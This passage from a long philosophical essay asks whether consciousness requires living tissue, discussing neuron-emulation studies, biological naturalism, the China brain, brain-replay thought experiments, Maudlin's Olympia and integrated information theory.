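| The cortical neuron without NMDA receptors | One layer of 128 units | 43 milliseconds | 0.991 |
| The full cortical neuron | Seven layers of 128 units | 153 milliseconds | 0.991 |

The researchers trained 137 networks of various sizes on the two versions of the cortical neuron. For the full version, only networks with five to eight layers reached the target of 0.991. Comparing the last two rows shows that most of the difficulty comes from NMDA receptors spread over branching dendrites. Human neurons seem harder still. In a later comparison that Shapira and colleagues describe, networks of every depth tested did worse at imitating a human pyramidal neuron than a rat one.

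These figures describe a model of a neuron that contained no glia, diffusing gases, growth or metabolism, so the study did not measure how hard those would be to copy. It also does not prove that a shallower network couldn't work, since in theory a single layer can approximate almost any such rule if it is wide enough. A high score still allows errors. When Beniaguev and his colleagues tested the simple neuron, they accepted false alarms in 0.2% of milliseconds, or about two extra impulses a second, though some of these may have been real impulses predicted slightly too early or late.

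The study is good evidence that a neuron is not a switch, and people often cite it as proof, but the seven-layer network that imitated the neuron was itself made of simple units. If every neuron in the cortex needed 896 units (seven layers of 128), copying all 16 billion neurons would take about 14 trillion. The copying imagined in the simple case for substrate independence would therefore need far more units, but the study doesn't show that a dendrite computes anything a network of switches can't.

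### A finer description of the same cell

People who think consciousness needs only the right organisation can add everything else on the list to their description of the system, as they did with the brainstem's chemicals. A branch of a dendrite becomes a component, and the concentration of nitric oxide in each place becomes part of the system's state. This description is far longer than a wiring diagram, but it still doesn't specify what anything is made of. On this view, the discoveries about neurons show that the description must be more detailed, but they don't support the idea that the parts must be alive.

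Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, thinks the reply assumes a perfect functional duplicate in another material, an idea that doesn't make sense to him. Suppose a process in the duplicate takes a millisecond longer, or two processes that ran exactly together are now slightly out of sync. Even if we call these differences too small to matter, they are still differences in what the system does. On his view, two systems can be more or less similar in function, but there is no level of detail at which they are simply the same.

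Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy. The same input can produce slightly different responses, so a substitute is good enough if its response falls within the range the cell might have produced. Godfrey-Smith replies that a neuron's activity also changes how it responds to later inputs, so small differences will build up over time.

Small differences between the duplicate and the original would accumulate, but noise has the same effect in an ordinary brain. If a neuron had fired a millisecond later this morning, the consequences would have spread by now, and nobody would expect the person to be less conscious as a result. Accumulated differences are a problem for the duplicate only if they are of a kind that noise doesn't produce, such as a steady drift away from how living brains behave. We would need experiments to find out whether a given substitute would drift. Godfrey-Smith does show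 that we can't conclude much about real machines from Chalmers's principle until somebody decides how much similarity is enough.

### Causal powers, entangled roles and energy

Biological naturalists agree that the switch model leaves out something consciousness needs, but they disagree about what it is. Searle, who gave the view its name, held that brains cause consciousness and that anything else that did so would need causal powers at least equal to theirs. He thought the mind was as likely to depend on particular biochemistry as photosynthesis or milk production. He didn't insist on human biochemistry, and said it was an empirical question whether Martians with brains made of something else might also have minds. But he never identified the causal powers, so his account doesn't tell an engineer how to make a machine conscious.

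The philosopher Rosa Cao argues, in Seth's summary, that substitutes might fail because evolution keeps adding new functions to existing parts, until each part has so many ties to the others that hardly anything else could replace it. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a gas that a silicon replacement would have to detect, in real or simulated form, at an unmanageable number of places. The gas also widens blood vessels, so a device that copied only its effects on neurons would leave the surrounding tissue short of blood.

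Cao accepts that roles matter and adds that very few materials can fill them. Chandaria and colleagues treat such views as limits on which materials can carry out an organisation, not as alternatives to the idea that organisation matters. A functionalist could answer that some of nitric oxide's jobs exist only because brains are alive. For example, nitric oxide widens blood vessels, which is useless in a brain without them. Cao's argument also requires that the jobs that matter to experience can't be separated from those that keep cells alive, and nobody has shown this yet.

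The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that energy is enough to refute substrate independence. He reasoned that real information processing needs energy, and that the amount depends on the material, so the processing can't be independent of the material. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while Intel's Hala Point uses up to 2,600 watts for 1.15 billion units that are much simpler than neurons. At that rate, 86 billion units would need about 194,000 watts, nearly 10,000 times as much as a brain.

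An animal whose brain needed 194,000 watts could never have found enough to eat, so energy may well explain why evolution made brains the way it did. But a data centre can easily supply that much power. Thagard's argument shows that a network must be made of something that can power it. No defender of substrate independence denies this, since they claim only that more than one material would work.

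Seth bases a subtler argument about energy on Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". Computers use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, which is why the same program gives the same result on different machines. A brain, which has little energy to spare, may instead rely on the quirks of its own cells, so that its computation can't be moved to other hardware and ends when the cells die. If so, copying a particular person's mind would be very difficult, but this wouldn't rule out experiences in a machine with quirks of its own.

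### Rhythms, continuous quantities and staying alive

Godfrey-Smith looks beyond single cells to the large-scale electrical rhythms that an EEG picks up. These come largely from slower movements of charge across membranes, not just from impulses. He suggests that felt experience depends on these rhythms combined with point-to-point signalling across synapses.

Some of Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes from flies. In a 2020 study, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, each flickering at its own rate, and looked for those rates in the flies' brain activity. The flies normally favoured the large object. When the researchers used light to switch on a reward circuit whenever the small object was present, the flies began to favour that object, and a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second in their brains synchronised with its flicker. A fly's brain has only about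 200,000 neurons and nothing like a cortex, so Godfrey-Smith thinks very different nervous systems share these rhythms.

Godfrey-Smith also thinks these rhythms would explain why experience comes as a whole. At any moment a person has something in focus, other things in the background, a sense of their body, and a mood that affects all of these. A single pattern of activity that every sense can disturb would have these features. But the fly experiments measured attention, and nobody knows whether flies experience anything. Block has objected that electric lights flicker at many frequencies, so if the rhythms mattered much, lighting ought to affect our experience more noticeably than it does. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question. He also allows that an artificial system with the right rhythms might be conscious without being alive, so his view requires brain-like hardware but not living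 tissue.

Milinkovic and Aru defend a similar middle position, which they call biological computationalism, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* gives its two main claims. The first is that brains mix separate events, such as impulses, with continuous quantities, such as voltages and concentrations in fluid. The second is that brain processing can't be divided into levels, because molecules, cells and whole networks all affect one another, an arrangement that saves energy. An ordinary computer does have separate levels, so a programmer can ignore the transistors.

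Nothing in this style of computation obviously requires cells. Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* describes the kind of machine that might be conscious, one whose software can't be neatly separated from its hardware and whose computing depends on real time and energy. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru don't fully spell out how these features are linked to consciousness. The objection is fair, because they mainly describe how brains differ from computers. A liver also mixes continuous chemistry with processes at many scales, so they would need to explain why a liver isn't conscious.

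Seth gives life a larger role. He starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, and that the brain keeps correcting this guess by comparing its predictions with the signals that arrive. The brain also predicts the state of its own body, mainly to control it. For example, it expects a temperature near 37°C and acts to keep it there. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad, while seeing a chair is mostly just an experience of a chair.

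He then connects prediction with staying alive, through a theory called the free energy principle. It defines how surprising a signal is as

surprise = −ln(probability of the signal)

A signal that an organism expects 90% of the time has a surprise of about 0.1, and one that it expects 0.1% of the time has a surprise of about 6.9. An organism survives only within a narrow range of states, so it needs to keep surprise low on average. It can't calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce a related quantity:

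free energy = surprise + the gap between its guess about what caused the signal and the best possible guess

The gap is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. Under certain assumptions, an organism can lower its free energy by reducing its prediction errors. Seth argues that this process extends down to single cells, which resist decay by continually rebuilding their own parts and boundaries. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. Unlike a car factory, a cell produces itself, so Seth thinks what it does can't be separated from what it is.

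Seth describes a weaker view, that consciousness depends on functions that only certain materials can perform, perhaps only living ones. He favours a stronger view, that the material is part of the function, as real food is part of digestion. On that view, a conscious machine would have to be alive, but it wouldn't have to be made of carbon compounds.

The step from prediction to life is the most doubtful part of Seth's argument. The free energy in the equation measures a model's errors, while the free energy a cell uses up in metabolism is a physical quantity. Seth thinks the two are in some sense the same but acknowledges that researchers dispute this. His account of emotion is more persuasive, but it explains why creatures that must stay alive have the feelings they do, and doesn't rule out other creatures having other feelings for other reasons. He doesn't claim that all living things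 are conscious, and he leaves open what separates those that are from those that aren't.

### Roles and the mechanisms that fill them

In *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), Block uses the distinction between role and realiser to state the disagreement in general terms. The roles are computational, such as storing a memory or making information available for speech. A computer and a brain may both store a memory, but the realiser is charges on a chip in the computer and changes at synapses in the brain. Computational functionalists think only the roles matter to consciousness. Block thinks they have neglected the possibility that some of the realisers matter too.

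He points out that this makes it awkward to decide which creatures are conscious. An insect has neurons much like ours but can do few of the things a person can, whereas an AI system may do many of them without neurons. The AI system is the better candidate for consciousness if roles matter most, and the insect is if realisers do. So it may be inconsistent to treat a bee's nervous system as evidence that the bee feels pain while dismissing a machine's lack of one as irrelevant.

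Block suggests that the way neurons keep converting signals from electrical to chemical form and back might matter for consciousness. An impulse travels along the axon as a change in voltage, crosses the synapse as a chemical, and becomes a change in voltage again on the other side. Godfrey-Smith offers a more ordinary explanation for this. A brain that relied on spreading chemicals would be slow, and one with only direct electrical connections would not change easily with experience. Chemical synapses give an animal both speed and the ability to learn. That would explain why brains alternate between the two kinds of signal, but it gives no reason to think the alternation feels like something.

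### When the evidence could count

Klatzmann and Doerig divide all biological views into two kinds, according to whether living matter can process information in ways that machines cannot, even in principle. If it can't, a biological view must hold that consciousness needs living matter anyway, and they think no report could ever support such a view. One example is the view that features beneath the computational level matter in themselves. They cite Block for this idea, though they don't try to classify particular philosophers.

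If living matter processes information in ways that machines can't, the view that consciousness needs living tissue is testable. But its defenders have to show both that only biology can provide the feature they name and that experience varies with it. Klatzmann and Doerig think existing proposals usually make progress on one of these and neglect the other.

The dendrites of pyramidal neurons are a good example. In 2020 Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum stimulated the upper dendrites of these cells in mice. When the mice were awake, the signal reached the cell body and made it fire more. Under several anaesthetics, the dendrites still responded but the signal no longer reached the cell body. A testable view needs a difference like this between the conscious and unconscious brain, although anaesthetics change many other things as well. But an engineer could easily build a circuit with two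 linked parts and a switch that separates them, so the result does not show that the parts must be alive.

| Feature | Does experience vary with it? | Could only living matter have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between a neuron's upper dendrites and its cell body | It fails under anaesthesia in mice. | No reason to think so. |
| Large-scale rhythms | They change with attention, sleep and anaesthesia. | Godfrey-Smith thinks that a machine might have them. |
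| Continuous quantities | Nobody has shown that their exact values matter. | No. Analogue machines use them too. |
| Self-production | Nobody has varied it while keeping the brain's signals the same. | Machines today don't rebuild themselves as cells do, though a future one might. |

The row on continuous quantities covers a common way to distinguish brains from digital computers. In a chaotic system, a minute difference at the start leads to a completely different course later. A digital machine rounds numbers, so it can't follow the exact course of a chaotic brain. Klatzmann and Doerig compare this with weather forecasting, where rounding ruins a forecast for a particular day next month, but climate models still get typical weather patterns right. Anyone who thinks that rounding would abolish experience has to explain why experience depends on the exact course rather than the typical pattern.

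Self-production is the feature closest to what most people mean by life, and the hardest to test. A drug could slow a neuron's protein production, but that would eventually change the neuron's signals too. Any change in experience could then be explained either by the loss of self-production or by the change in switching. Klatzmann and Doerig ask those who think self-production matters to say which abilities it makes possible. If they answer that it matters regardless of the abilities it makes possible, their view is again untestable.

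A testable biological view can be compatible with computational functionalism. If consciousness requires a kind of information processing that only living cells can do, then functionalists are right that consciousness depends on information processing, and biological naturalists are right that no silicon machine will be conscious.

### Can a claim be true if nobody can test it?

A claim can be true even if it can never be tested. For example, Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs when he died, though no evidence will ever show which. Klatzmann and Doerig object only that such a claim is of no use to science.

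This counts against the untestable view less than it may seem to, because the view's denial is just as hard to test. If no experiment could show that someone with a perfect chip in place of some neurons has lost an experience, none could show that they have kept it. Klatzmann and Doerig would say that the person's report shows it. But our reasons for trusting reports, like Chalmers's rule about rational people, come from living brains, so applying them to a different material assumes part of what is in dispute. The argument is a good reason for researchers to work on testable versions of biological naturalism, but not for believing that organisation is enough.

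Without a test, each side relies on what seems the natural assumption. Seth notes that everything we know to be conscious is alive, which he thinks makes his view no more speculative than its rival. Klatzmann and Doerig answer that everything we know to be conscious also lives on Earth, and nobody concludes that consciousness requires the Earth. Their comparison is a little unfair, since being alive affects what a brain does from moment to moment in a way that being on Earth doesn't. Still, known conscious creatures have so much in common, including carbon, water, cells and neurons, that we can't tell which of these things is essential by observing them.

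### What alien life would suggest

Studying life on other planets would be one way to resolve this difficulty, but nobody has found any. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue that we can draw a conclusion even without finding it. They start from the principle that, without evidence to the contrary, we shouldn't assume that we occupy a special place in the universe. The universe is so large that creatures with complex societies and technology have probably evolved many times. We would be remarkably lucky if we were conscious and nearly all of them weren't. They conclude that, by default, we should assume that these creatures are conscious too.

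The argument applies to living tissue because life that began separately would probably have a different chemistry from ours. Suppose there are 1,000 such species and only ten have anything like our neurons. If neurons are necessary for consciousness, 990 species discuss their pains, comfort their children and write poems about the colour of their skies without experiencing anything, and we happen to be among the other ten. It seems more likely that some of the other chemistries can also support consciousness.

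A biological naturalist might object that most of the 1,000 species may have something like neurons, if Godfrey-Smith is right that alternating between electrical and chemical signals is nearly the only way to build a fast brain that can learn. More basically, all 1,000 species are alive. The argument counts against a view like Searle's only if it limits the necessary causal powers to chemistry like ours, which Searle declined to do. Nor does it count against Seth's view that any kind of life might be enough. The argument therefore supports multiple realisability but falls well short of establishing substrate independence.

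Schwitzgebel and Pober don't extend the argument to machines designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness. If an alien that evolved on its own talks about pain, the best explanation may be that it feels pain. But imitation already explains why a machine that learned from human examples produces the same words. Its words are therefore weaker evidence of consciousness, though this doesn't show that the machine is unconscious.

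Schwitzgebel also challenges views that detach consciousness from psychology, by which he means what a creature perceives, remembers, wants and says. If two species are alike in all of these, it is hard to see why a difference in their chemistry should give experience to one and not the other. On such a view, the unconscious species would write the same books about consciousness as we do. It would even argue, as a defender of the view might, that its being conscious isn't luck, because only a conscious creature could wonder about its luck. Whatever leads that species to write its books would be enough to explain ours, so our experience would play no part in our saying that we have it. A biological naturalist can avoid this result by holding that living matter changes how a creature thinks and what it reports, but would then have to name the change and submit the claim to the tests that Klatzmann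 and Doerig ask for.

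## A network made of people or pipes, and neurons with no connections

Philosophers have imagined networks with a brain's organisation built from people, water pipes or beer cans, usually to make it seem absurd that organisation could be enough for consciousness. Others have imagined keeping a brain's living neurons and their firing but removing the connections between them. People who think organisation is enough find these cases harder to answer than a network of chips, because they must say exactly what they mean by organisation.

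### The China brain

In "The Game", a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematicians in a stadium pass numbers to one another according to rules. They later learn that they have together translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, though none of them knows Portuguese. In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Davis applied the idea to pain, describing a system with telephone lines and offices full of clerks in place of nerves. If pain is a functional role, the system is in pain whenever the clerks do the right jobs.

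In the best-known version, from *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagines a human-looking body with little men in its hollow head. Lights show them which signals have arrived from the sense organs, buttons send signals to the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man has one job. For example, if the card shows G and light 17 comes on, he presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together, these jobs form a table like Putnam's, so the body behaves as a particular person would. Block then replaces the men with the people of China, about a billion at the time. Each has a two-way radio, satellites display the letter on the card, and together they run the body for an hour.

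Each citizen in Block's story carries out one line of a table, though people often retell it with each citizen playing a neuron. Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a human mind would need at least 10 to the power of 30 million citizens. The eye alone would require a number of that size, since 100 million light-sensitive cells that are each on or off allow 2 to the power of 100 million possible inputs. A crowd that follows a table also has only one state at a time, whereas a brain has billions of parts that change together. The crowd therefore lacks the brain's functional organisation at the level of neurons, so someone who accepts Chalmers's principle can agree that Block's crowd feels nothing, but can't say this about a crowd in which people do the work of neurons.

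China now has about 1.4 billion people, so each would have to play about 61 of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A person can lose the cerebellum and stay conscious, and if its neurons were left out, each would play about 12. If every signal took a second instead of a millisecond, the crowd would run a thousand times slower than a brain.

Even that is optimistic. If each neuron has 5,000 synapses and each synapse is active once a second, a person playing 12 neurons has to handle 60,000 incoming signals for every second of brain activity. The last column assumes that they handle one signal a second.

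| Brain activity | One second for each millisecond | One second for each incoming signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 42 days |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 6.8 years |

Faster people would not solve the problem completely, because a radio signal takes about 17 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres.

In 1980 Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes that matched the synapses in a Chinese speaker's brain. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (1984), he described a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills. He stressed that, on the view he was attacking, such a machine with the right program must, and not merely might, have thoughts and feelings. Pipes and cans are a better test than a crowd of whether consciousness needs living tissue, because everyone in the crowd is alive and has a brain. A biological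 naturalist who denies that the crowd is conscious has to say that living parts are not enough unless they form the right kind of living whole.

### How much the absurdity proves

Block's argument is short:

1. Functionalism says that an experience, such as a pain, is a functional state.
2. The crowd can be in that state.
3. It seems that the crowd would feel nothing.
4. So we have some reason to doubt that the experience is a functional state.

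Block admits that intuitions like the one in step 3 often mislead people, who once found it obvious that the Earth doesn't move. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to give rise to experience, but they do. Block had already answered this objection in 1978, arguing that we can dismiss our doubts about brains because we have brains ourselves and know they can have experiences, but we have no such knowledge about crowds.

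The objection is about how far to trust the feeling of absurdity, so Block's point about what we know, though correct, does not answer it. The feeling that mere matter could not have experiences is wrong about brains, the one case we can check, so it is weak evidence about networks of pipes or people.

Block also points out that the crowd's builders designed it to imitate a person, so the design is enough to explain why its body screams and winces. This removes one reason to think the crowd feels pain, but gives us no reason to think it doesn't.

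We may also find no pain in the China brain because we tend to picture a single citizen with a radio. But nobody expects a single neuron to feel pain either. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, imagines a man who shuffles cards according to a program that is supposed to produce a toothache. We wouldn't expect the man's own tooth to hurt; any toothache would belong to the system he is running. Searle rejects this kind of reply about understanding Chinese, because he thinks that if the man can't work out what the symbols mean, neither can the whole system. That objection doesn't obviously apply to a toothache, which doesn't have to mean anything.

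Block thinks a system can feel pain even if its parts have minds of their own. Putnam had ruled this out by definition, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain. Block imagines tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons and imitate those particles perfectly. A traveller who eats food made of this matter for a few years comes to consist mostly of spaceships, but Block thinks the traveller would still feel pain, because the synapses work as before. He says the crowd is different because the psychology and neuroscience that are true of us need not apply to it. His case is therefore weaker against a crowd that copies a brain neuron by neuron, since much of what we know about neural networks would apply to that crowd.

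### Could it be too slow or too big?

A functionalist who wants to deny that China could have a headache might say that the crowd is too slow. Block, a critic of functionalism, doesn't think speed should matter. We might meet intelligent creatures who seem almost motionless to us, and discover from time-lapse films that they hold conversations. They might need slowed-down films to make sense of us.

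Maudlin imagines an even slower system, a computer that carries out one step every thousand years and is disassembled for 999 of those years. It would still be running the same program. He finds it very odd that such a machine could have an experience over billions of years, but he can't turn the oddness into an argument.

Functionalists have trouble claiming that speed matters. Chalmers defines organisation by how each state depends on earlier ones, not by how many milliseconds pass between them, so a brain that slows down evenly keeps its organisation. To exclude the crowd, a functionalist would have to add a minimum speed, and would then face a new version of the fading argument. If a silicon brain and its surroundings were slowed by 1% at a time, after about 700 steps the brain would run a thousand times more slowly but would still report vivid experiences. If it had no experiences by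 then, they must have vanished at one small step or faded without its noticing. A functionalist who argues against the need for living tissue by saying that Joe couldn't be so wrong about his own experiences can't easily accept the same error here.

Someone who thinks physical rhythms matter has a better reason to care about speed. The rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second in Grabowska's flies would become one cycle every 33 to 50 seconds in a brain slowed a thousandfold. Size could also matter if consciousness depends on an electric field, because people spread across China wouldn't produce a field like a brain's. But both answers rely on physical properties that an abstract description of the organisation leaves out.

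### Neurons scattered across the universe

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain" (1981) starts from the idea that the state of a man's nervous system determines what he experiences. In Maudlin's summary, the connections between the man's neurons first become longer, which spreads the neurons apart. Longer connections would delay the signals, so "impulse cartridges" replace the connections and stimulate each neuron when its signals would have arrived. The neurons can now be anywhere and end up scattered across the universe, but each still fires exactly when it would have in the man's head.

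If the pattern of firing is enough for experience, these neurons are still having the man's experience. But then it is hard to see why they must all come from one person. The world's 8.2 billion people have about 7 × 10²⁰ neurons. If, very roughly, each fires once a second on average, independently of the others, the chance that a neuron fires in three particular milliseconds of the next tenth of a second, and in no others, is a little under one in a billion. About 600 billion neurons would therefore fire in that pattern. For practically every neuron in your brain, somebody else would have one that fires in the same milliseconds. Together, these matching neurons, spread across billions of people, would have your experience for that tenth of a second.

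Maudlin thinks a functionalist can reject Zuboff's idea of a pattern. In a normal brain, neuron B fires because neuron A did, and if A had stayed silent, B might have too. Once the cartridges are in place, B fires regardless of what A does. The neurons no longer have functional roles, so they no longer share the original brain's organisation.

### Playing a brain's activity back

A more recent version uses techniques that neuroscientists already apply to single cells. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine recording the firing of every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it, then playing the recording back into the same neurons. During the replay, a voltage clamp controls the voltage in each neuron's cell body and overrides all the signals the neuron receives.

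They then change her brain in steps, without changing when any neuron fires, and ask at each step whether she still experiences green.

| Step | What happens to the connections | The problem with saying that experience stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Replay in the intact brain | They still carry signals, but these no longer affect when neurons fire. | The same firing came with experience during the recording. |
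| Replay with the synapses blocked by light | Neurons release their transmitters, but no current flows through the receptors. | The synapses were already making no difference to the firing. |
| Replay after surgeons remove the visual cortex | The living tissue is now in separate places. | The parts had already stopped affecting one another. |

Anyone who says the patient still experiences green after the last step has no obvious reason to change their answer if the surgeons keep cutting until every neuron is disconnected from the others, as in Zuboff's story.

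The experiment keeps the tissue and changes the organisation, which most injuries don't do. But her responses could not settle whether she experiences the green light. She presses the button at every step because the replay also drives the neurons that control her hand. Asking her after the first step wouldn't help much either, because if the replayed firing changed her synapses as the original firing did, she would remember a green light whether or not she had experienced one.

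Gidon and colleagues think that several theories of consciousness give no clear reason to conclude that experience stops. One is global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The replay reproduces the same widespread activity. But a supporter of the theory could answer that broadcasting also requires one area to change what the others do, which doesn't happen during the replay.

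Searle, a biological naturalist, often compared consciousness with digestion, which a computer can simulate without digesting anything. But Gidon and colleagues point out that replaying the recorded activity of a stomach's muscles and glands in the same stomach would digest food. So biological naturalists also have to either accept that replaying a brain's activity should produce consciousness, or concede that the comparison with digestion leaves out something important about how neurons affect one another.

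The answer could eventually matter to people with visual implants. Fernández's electrodes stimulated some neurons, and the rest of the visual system could still respond to them. A far more powerful implant might control so many neurons that they could no longer influence one another. If experience depends on that influence, adding electrodes would improve sight up to a point and then make it worse.

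### Machinery that never moves

Suppose experience stops as soon as the replay begins, because the neurons no longer make one another fire. Experience may require neurons to actually cause one another's activity, or it may require a network that would have behaved differently if its inputs had been different. A normal brain meets both conditions, so we need an unusual case to tell which one matters.

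Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated a network of five artificial neurons. Green light made all five fire, whereas red or blue light made only one fire. The researchers recorded the response to green light and then connected each neuron to a device that injected current only if the neuron departed from the recording. When they showed green light again, the device injected no current, and the neurons drove one another as usual. When they showed red light, the device forced the network to respond as if the light were green.

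One could in principle connect such devices to a whole brain, so the argument does not depend on five simulated neurons seeing green. If experience depends on what the brain would have done with other inputs, turning the devices on could change or end a person's experience of green even though they never inject any current.

Maudlin had reached a similar result for computers, using a machine he called Olympia. He starts with a clockwork machine, Klara, that runs a program supposed to produce an experience, such as a toothache. Klara stores each 1 as a full trough of water and each 0 as an empty one. He then builds Olympia as follows:

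1. He arranges the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them during one particular run.
2. He builds a simple arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs as Klara would. The arm ignores what is in them, so it isn't computing anything interesting.
3. Beside each trough he places a copy of Klara, with a block of wood jamming its gears. If the trough doesn't contain what it should, a float moves, pulls a chain and frees that copy to take over.

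Olympia now responds correctly to any arrangement of full and empty troughs, so it is running Klara's program. But on the run Maudlin built it for, every trough is full or empty as expected, so no float moves, the copies of Klara stay still, and only the arm operates.

Maudlin argues that a computational theory of consciousness can't accept all three of these claims:

- running the right program is enough for the experience;
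- having the experience requires a non-trivial computation;
- whether a system has an experience at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second that the arm alone doesn't. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so the third claim implies that either both have a toothache or neither does. Suppose the chains slowly rust while Olympia repeats the run. Once a float's pull would snap them, she can no longer run the program, so her toothache should stop. Yet no float ever pulls a chain, and nothing else about the run has changed.

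One could reply that her activity does change, because what she would do with other troughs has changed. Maudlin compares this to removing pins that the ball never touches from a pinball table. The ball would now take a different path if it started elsewhere, but its actual path and the explanation for it are unchanged.

### Choosing what the organisation has to include

These cases separate three views of what experience depends on.

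| What experience depends on | Replay that overrides the neurons' inputs | Device that never has to act | What one has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern of firing | Experience continues. | Experience continues. | Scattered neurons can share an experience, even if they belong to different people. |
| Parts actually affecting one another | It stops. | It continues. | Connections that play no part at the time make no difference. |
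| What the system would do with other inputs | It stops or changes. | It stops or changes. | Idle machinery can determine whether someone is in pain. |

The middle view looks the most attractive. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) defends computational theories in roughly this way, arguing that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. The contents of the troughs don't drive Olympia's arm, so on this account she isn't computing and isn't a counterexample to those theories.

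The middle view has difficulty with parts that affect the outcome by staying inactive. An AND gate stays off if one of its inputs is off, and a neuron may fire because another neuron that usually inhibits it is silent. The natural way to explain why this silence made a difference is to say that the neuron would not have fired if the inhibiting one had. But that explanation depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the middle view was supposed to avoid.

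Integrated information theory measures consciousness by the ways in which a system's parts can affect one another, whether or not they are doing so at the moment. On this theory, someone whose colour neurons are silent but able to fire sees grey, while someone whose colour neurons cannot fire has no experience of colour. Brette objects in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails* that this difference has no effect on the rest of the brain. If an experimenter secretly cooled silent neurons so that they couldn't fire, the person couldn't notice. Chalmers finds the same kind of undetectable change implausible in his dancing qualia argument.

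Ignoring alternatives altogether creates a different problem for anyone who thinks consciousness is computation. A rock warming in the sun changes slightly from moment to moment, so we can match its first thousand states, one by one, to the thousand states a program passes through. If running a program means only passing through a matching series of states, the rock has run the program. Chalmers rules this out by requiring that a system would also respond correctly to other inputs. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that this requirement can't rescue a computational account of experience.

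Maudlin's argument threatens Chalmers's principle less than the theory it attacks. Under the principle, functional isomorphs have the same experiences, but it leaves open whether a system with a different organisation has any. Chalmers could therefore hold that Olympia has a toothache while her chains work without holding that the toothache stops when they rust. But if the toothache continues, so might the experience of a brain under replay, and he would need to explain why the brain's original organisation mattered.

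None of this shows that experience needs living tissue. Maudlin argues against the idea that running a program is enough for consciousness. He says his argument leaves open the possibility that a brain made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious, provided that its parts really affect one another as neurons do. Zuboff's scattered neurons are all alive, so a biological naturalist who denies that they share an experience must agree that the connections between living cells matter too.

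## A brain simulated on a digital computer

An ordinary computer running a program that describes neurons is very different from a brain built from silicon parts that affect one another as neurons do. In a living brain, neuron A affects neuron B through a fibre between them. In a simulation, A and B are numbers in the computer's memory, and no wire runs directly from the place that stores A to the place that stores B. To update B, the processor fetches A's number, multiplies it by the strength of the synapse, adds the contributions of B's other inputs and stores the result. It then uses the same circuits to update the next neuron.

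People who agree that living tissue doesn't matter can still disagree about whether this machine has the brain's organisation. Computational functionalists think it has everything consciousness requires, because the number for neuron B depends on the number for neuron A just as B depends on A in the brain. Chalmers agrees, because the voltages that store A's number affect the voltages that store B's, even if the processor comes between them. Defenders of integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, think the physical parts must themselves affect one another in the right way.

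Under integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness does not depend on what a system's parts are made of. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. A conventional computer would not be conscious, whatever software it ran, because it would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure. IIT therefore conflicts with both biological naturalism and computational functionalism.

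| System | Computational functionalism | IIT | Biological naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conventional computer running a perfect simulation of a brain | Conscious | Next to no experience | Not conscious |
| Hardware with a physical unit for each neuron, wired like the brain | Conscious | Conscious | Not conscious, unless it is also alive |

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, compare a simulated brain with a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. The comparison doesn't show that a simulated brain lacks consciousness unless consciousness is like gravity. A simulated calculator really adds, and computational functionalists think consciousness is more like adding.

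### A loop, a chain and a cut

IIT's defenders start from features they think every experience has, then ask what a physical system would need in order to have them too. One of these features is unity. In Tononi and Koch's example, someone reading the word "honeymoon" has a single experience, not an experience of "honey" plus a separate experience of "moon". They infer that a conscious system must also be a unit, meaning that dividing it would change how its parts affect one another.

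Two small networks show how this works. In the loop, units A and B each copy the other's last state. In the chain, A copies a signal from outside, B copies A, and nothing runs from B back to A. To cut a connection, we replace the signals it carries with coin flips and see how much less likely the network's next state becomes. If the intact network was certain to enter that state, the loss in bits is

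loss = log₂(1 ÷ probability of that state after the cut)

Suppose A is on and B is off in the loop. At the next step, A will be off and B will be on. If coin flips replace the signals from A to B, B has only a 50% chance of switching on, so the loss is log₂(1 ÷ 0.5), or 1 bit.

| Signals that the coin flips replace | Loss in the loop | Loss in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
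| From B to A | 1 bit | 0 bits, because there are none |
| Smallest loss | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The network's score is the smallest loss caused by any of the cuts, on the principle that a system is only as unified as its weakest division. Each cut works in one direction at a time because IIT requires every part both to affect the rest and to be affected by it. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the full calculation, which also covers what could have caused the present state and uses the lower of the two results.

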